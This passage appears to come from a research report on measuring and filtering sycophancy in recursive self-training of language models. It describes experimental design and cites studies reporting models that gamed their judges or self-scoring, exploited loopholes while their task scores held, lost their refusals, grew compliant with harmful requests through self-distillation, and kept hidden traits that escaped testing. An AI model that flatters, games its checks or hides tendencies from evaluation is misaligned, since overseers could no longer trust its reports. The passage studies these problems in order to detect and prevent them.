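| Weak filter, six rounds | 5% | 4.7% | 84,000 |
| Weak filter, one round | 5% | 4.95% | 3 million |

The judge in the third row detects 80% of flattery and wrongly flags 5% of plain answers. With this judge, the measured rate would fall from 5.75% to 5.38%, a drop that is smaller than the real one and harder to see among the false alarms.

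These numbers are for independent answers. With eight answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same prompt, the developer would need 4.5 times as many answers. Giving both models the same prompts reduces the number needed somewhat, because differences between prompts then partly cancel.

Testing after every round also makes false positives more likely. If nothing changes over six rounds, six tests at the 5% level have roughly a one-in-four chance of producing at least one. Dividing the 5% equally among the tests fixes this, but raises the figure in the second row from 4,700 outputs to about 7,200. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) similarly sets one limit for the whole run on how often updates are falsely accepted.

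Three million test outputs would precisely measure the difference between two particular models, but most of any difference would be drift. With 5,000 kept answers, drift in a single round is much larger than the weak filter's effect. To show that the filter lowers flattery on average, the developer would have to repeat the single-round training about 600 times with the filter and 600 times without it. If each run lasted six rounds, the developer would need about 100 of each.

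### Testing the filter instead of the model

Running the filter on answers that people have already labelled as flattering or plain takes much less work and requires no training. Distinguishing the weak filter's detection rate of 6% from its false alarm rate of 5% takes just over 8,100 answers of each kind. Testing a strong filter takes far fewer. With 100 flattering examples, a developer could estimate a detection rate of 80% to within about 8 percentage points.

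Finding the examples may take the most work. If 5% of answers flatter, people would have to read about 163,000 answers to find 8,100 flattering ones. Asking a model to flatter on purpose would be quicker, but its answers might be more gushing and easier to catch than natural flattery, which would make the estimate of d too high. The developer would also have to repeat the test as the model changed, since a filter can become less effective as the obvious cases disappear.

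A direct test of the filter measures s, but it can't show whether flattery reappears during training, whether the learner amplifies it, or how much its share drifts.

### Comparing three kinds of line

To separate those forces, a developer can run several independent lines, each a chain of models that starts from the same original and uses its own random seeds. The lines fall into three groups:

- Filtered lines use the real filter.
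- Random lines discard the same number of answers, chosen by lot.
- Unfiltered lines train on everything the model writes.

The filtered and random lines train on equally large sets in the same way, so a consistent difference between them comes from which answers the filter removed. The random and unfiltered lines differ only in the amount of data. Without the random lines, a developer could mistake the effect of training on less data for an effect of the filter.

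The gap in means between filtered and random lines gives the selection strength. If reappearance is small, then after t rounds

s = 1 − (odds in filtered lines / odds in random lines)^(1/t)

With a moderate filter (an s of 0.20), a reappearance rate of 0.001 and a starting share of 5%, the random lines should average about 5.3% flattery after three rounds and the filtered lines about 2.9%. The formula then gives an s of 0.19, which is slightly low because the same amount of new flattery is a larger proportional increase in the filtered lines, which have less of it. Repeating the calculation after each round would show whether the filter is weakening.

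The spread among the random lines gives the effective sample size, because these lines differ from each other only by chance. For a run much shorter than Ne rounds,

Ne = t·x(1 − x) / (variance among random lines − variance due to the test)

Suppose the random lines' shares have a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points after three rounds, and the developer tests each line on 5,000 independent answers. Then Ne is about 2,600. If the filter keeps 8,000 answers per round, Ne is lower than that because the answers are correlated, the training seed adds noise, or both.

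A few lines per group can be enough to estimate s but not Ne. With five lines in each group, the 2.4-point gap in the example would be nearly five times its standard error. But the true Ne could be anywhere from about an eighth of the estimate from the five random lines to almost three times it. With ten random lines, this range narrows to between 0.3 and 2.1 times the estimate.

When discarding answers at random in the control lines, the developer can match either the total number the filter keeps or the number it keeps for each prompt. A real filter may keep most answers to easy prompts and few to hard ones, which lowers Ne in the filtered lines. Matching the number per prompt reproduces this pattern, but if the filter reduces flattery partly by dropping the prompts that provoke it, the estimate of s will leave out that part of its effect. Matching only the total includes that part, but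 may overestimate Ne.

The seeds must be independent across rounds as well as across lines. *Break Step* (2026) studied loops that reused the same random draws to sample text in every generation. Seven of eight models quickly lost diversity in these loops but kept it when the draws were independent. A developer who fixed the sampling seed to make a run reproducible could mistake this loss of diversity for an effect of self-training.

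To estimate the reappearance rate, u, the developer needs to run the separate test described earlier, which trains a model on data that people have cleared of flattery. If u is 0.001, about ten of 10,000 answers from that model would be flattering, but a count of ten is compatible with any u from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. Finding no flattering answers in 3,000 would only suggest that u is below 0.001.

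Continuing for a few rounds without a filter helps show where the returning flattery comes from. If each model is trained from the last, flattery left in the weights will reappear at once and then stay level, whereas flattery that arises anew will grow by about the same amount each round. A second set of lines, restarted from the original model each round, would separate what passes through the data from what stays in the weights. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) makes this comparison for social bias.

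### The nearest published experiment

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* comes closest to this design. Dongxin Guo, Jikun Wu and Siu Ming Yiu trained two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, for ten generations. In each generation, the latest model wrote 50,000 passages. Depending on the condition, the researchers kept all of them, a random 70% or the best 70%, then fine-tuned the original model on those passages. A larger model chose the best passages by testing whether they could be used to answer questions, were free of contradictions and kept their meaning when summarised. Each condition was run with five seeds.

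The table gives results for LLaMA-2 after ten generations. The first measure, a correlation, shows how consistently sentences with similar meanings have similar structures. The second is accuracy at interpreting new combinations of familiar words.

| Measure | Start | No filter | Random 70% | Best 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link between structure and meaning | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy on new combinations | 34% | 21% | 23% | 41% |
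| Verb forms that are regular | 62% | 87% | 86% | 71% |

Random discarding made almost no difference, so the real filter's benefit did not come from training on fewer passages. Replacing the judge with a model from another family barely changed the first measure, from 0.48 to 0.47.

After three generations, the first measure was 0.47 without a filter, 0.47 with random discarding and 0.49 with the real filter, and the differences were not statistically significant. By the fifth generation, the lines with the real filter were clearly ahead. A three-round run, like several described earlier, would have ended before the effect appeared.

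We can test the formula for s on the verb forms. If we treat regular forms as the tendency, the filtered lines have odds of 71 to 29 and the random lines 86 to 14, which gives an s of about 0.09 per generation, even though nobody designed the filter to act on verbs. The estimate is crude because restarting from the original model in every generation adds a pull that the formula doesn't include.

Drift was probably not the main force in the unfiltered lines. Drift makes separate lines diverge, but a measure of the difference between these lines' outputs fell from 0.042 to 0.019. A bias that all the lines shared, such as the models' tendency toward regular patterns, explains this better. The spread among lines helps distinguish drift from a shared bias, so it is worth reporting along with the means.

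Guo and colleagues calculated most of their measures on the passages they had kept, so part of the gap may come from the latest filtering rather than from a change in the model. Their accuracy test avoids this problem because they questioned the model directly, and it shows a similar gap. The experiment is more seriously limited as a guide to purging because the researchers tracked linguistic structure, and a filter's effect on verb forms is weak evidence about its effect on sycophancy or unsafe behaviour.

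### Studies that followed behaviour over several rounds

Few studies have followed an unwanted behaviour through repeated self-training, and most of those had no filter aimed at it. None of these studies described here compares a filter with random discarding. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites work on unsafe, deceptive and sycophantic behaviour in self-modifying systems, but much of that work concerns agents that keep memories or change their tools.

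Roe and colleagues studied seven traits, including sycophancy and misalignment. In ordinary fine-tuning, traits mostly faded or stayed level, even over 20 rounds in one set of runs. When the models trained on free-form documents instead of answers, traits grew in only 12 of 270 runs. The clearest examples of growth used just 30 documents per round, and the growth disappeared when that number was raised to 50. Drift would produce roughly this pattern. But many of the models that showed strong growth also became repetitive or incoherent, which simple drift in one trait would not explain.

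The results differed when the researchers trained each model to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's. Traits then grew reliably if training continued from the previous model, but mostly did not if it restarted from the original. The measurements are imprecise because the researchers used only 12 test questions per trait.

Safety declined sharply in two other studies. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) tracked three small models through 500 steps of reinforcement learning on problems the models set themselves. The models' refusal rates on 520 harmful requests fell from 96–99% to 70–75%. Chance variation in the test could explain only a few points of this drop. The training rewarded success at the task and put no pressure on refusals, so the drop may be a side effect, but its cause is hard to establish without a comparison group.

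Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, trained models to answer as they would have if the prompt had also contained a short cue, such as "Excellent". They repeated this on 20 harmful requests that the models initially refused or answered safely. On a separate set of 440 harmful requests, compliance rose from 31% to 97% in Qwen3 14B and from 26% to 94% in Phi-4 14B. A control cue telling the model not to help produced no such rise. The results are averages over three seeds, and the increases are far too large to be sampling noise. However, the figures come from the point in training at which the models scored worst on two safety tests together, so they show how bad the behaviour became rather than where it settled.

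This experiment also shows a limit of filtering. The models' first responses were safe and the change came through transmission, so a filter that removed harmful answers would have had nothing to remove at the start.

In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) tracked political lean over 20 generations with five seeds, training a fresh model each generation on 4,000 posts from a growing pool of human and model-written text. The initial bias grew, shrank or reversed depending on the lean of the human posts. A developer who adds human data to a loop therefore needs to make the same additions in all three groups of lines, or the effect of those data could look like selection.

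*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) followed a harmless trait through repeated filtering. It extended the owl experiment to ten generations, starting from three owl-loving teachers. Each student was a fresh copy of the original model, trained on its teacher's filtered number sequences, and then became the next teacher. The first teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about animals. Their students did so in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The original model mentioned owls in none of its 300 answers.

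These figures give a measured counterpart to h, the fraction of a trait that reaches the student despite a perfect filter. This counterpart was about 0.56 in the first round and averaged about 0.9 over the next nine. Hidden transmission can therefore slow purging far more than in the earlier example, where h was 0.1. The rates may not be typical, because the researchers chose two of the three teachers for producing many usable number sequences and used LoRA, which seems to favour subliminal learning.

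### Why the filter cannot also be the test

A filter that misses some kind of flattery will also miss it when the developer uses the filter to measure success. In the earlier example with obvious and subtle flattery, the filter flags 8.4% of the original model's answers. After three rounds, 1.05% of answers still flatter, but the filter flags 5.0%, exactly its false alarm rate, so the developer would conclude that no flattery was left. Rajput and colleagues' checker was similarly misleading when it re-judged answers it had mostly approved already.

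The problem is worse if the filter changes along with the model. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* ran five rounds of training on 5,000 programs each, and in some lines the model chose the programs by scoring its own work. In the clearest failure, the scores rose while performance on separate programming tests fell. When Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B scored its own work, 32% of the programs it accepted in the fifth round ran successfully, compared with 33% in a line with no filter and 90% in a line that required programs to compile.

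That result is also a reason to use more than one outside test. On one set of programming problems, the same model's accuracy fell from 37% to 12% with self-scoring, to 10% with the compile check and to 4% with no filter. On another set, the compile check did best and self-scoring did worst. All three lines ended far below where they started, but a developer with only one of these tests could have misjudged which filter was better.

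The same point holds without any bias or cheating in the test. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that, when programs are scored under a time limit, a chain of updates can exist in which every step raises the timed score but lowers the untimed score, the number of tasks the program would solve with unlimited time. Over k rounds, the timed score rises from 0 to k while the untimed score falls from 2k to k, because each update replaces slow correct answers with fast correct answers on fewer tasks. The paper recommends using a short time limit in each round for speed and occasionally testing with a longer one.

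A different judge helps only if it measures the right thing. *Never Stop Thinking* compared seven models with and without interleaved reasoning. One judge preferred all seven with it, while a judge from another model family preferred all seven without it. Hiding the reasoning from the first judge removed most of the advantage in six of the seven comparisons. The researchers therefore relied on 688 yes-or-no requirements, such as whether an answer states a particular fact, written before anyone had seen the models' answers. Models trained to please a judge did better according to that judge but met fewer of these requirements when they reasoned.

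For flattery, the equivalent would be a fixed set of prompts in which the user's work has known faults, with a list of the criticisms an honest answer should contain. Such a test could catch an answer that leaves out a deserved criticism, even if its tone is plain. The answers should be a random sample of what the model writes before filtering, and people should score them without knowing which line they came from. General performance scores can't replace this test. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that models could learn to exploit loopholes while their ordinary task scores held steady or improved.

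The test also has to cover the conditions in which the model will be used. When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, their tenth-generation models never mentioned owls. The models' internal activity was still shifted toward that of the owl-loving teachers on every prompt, and the models mentioned owls again when the default instructions were restored. A developer who had tested only without those instructions would have concluded that the tendency had been completely purged.
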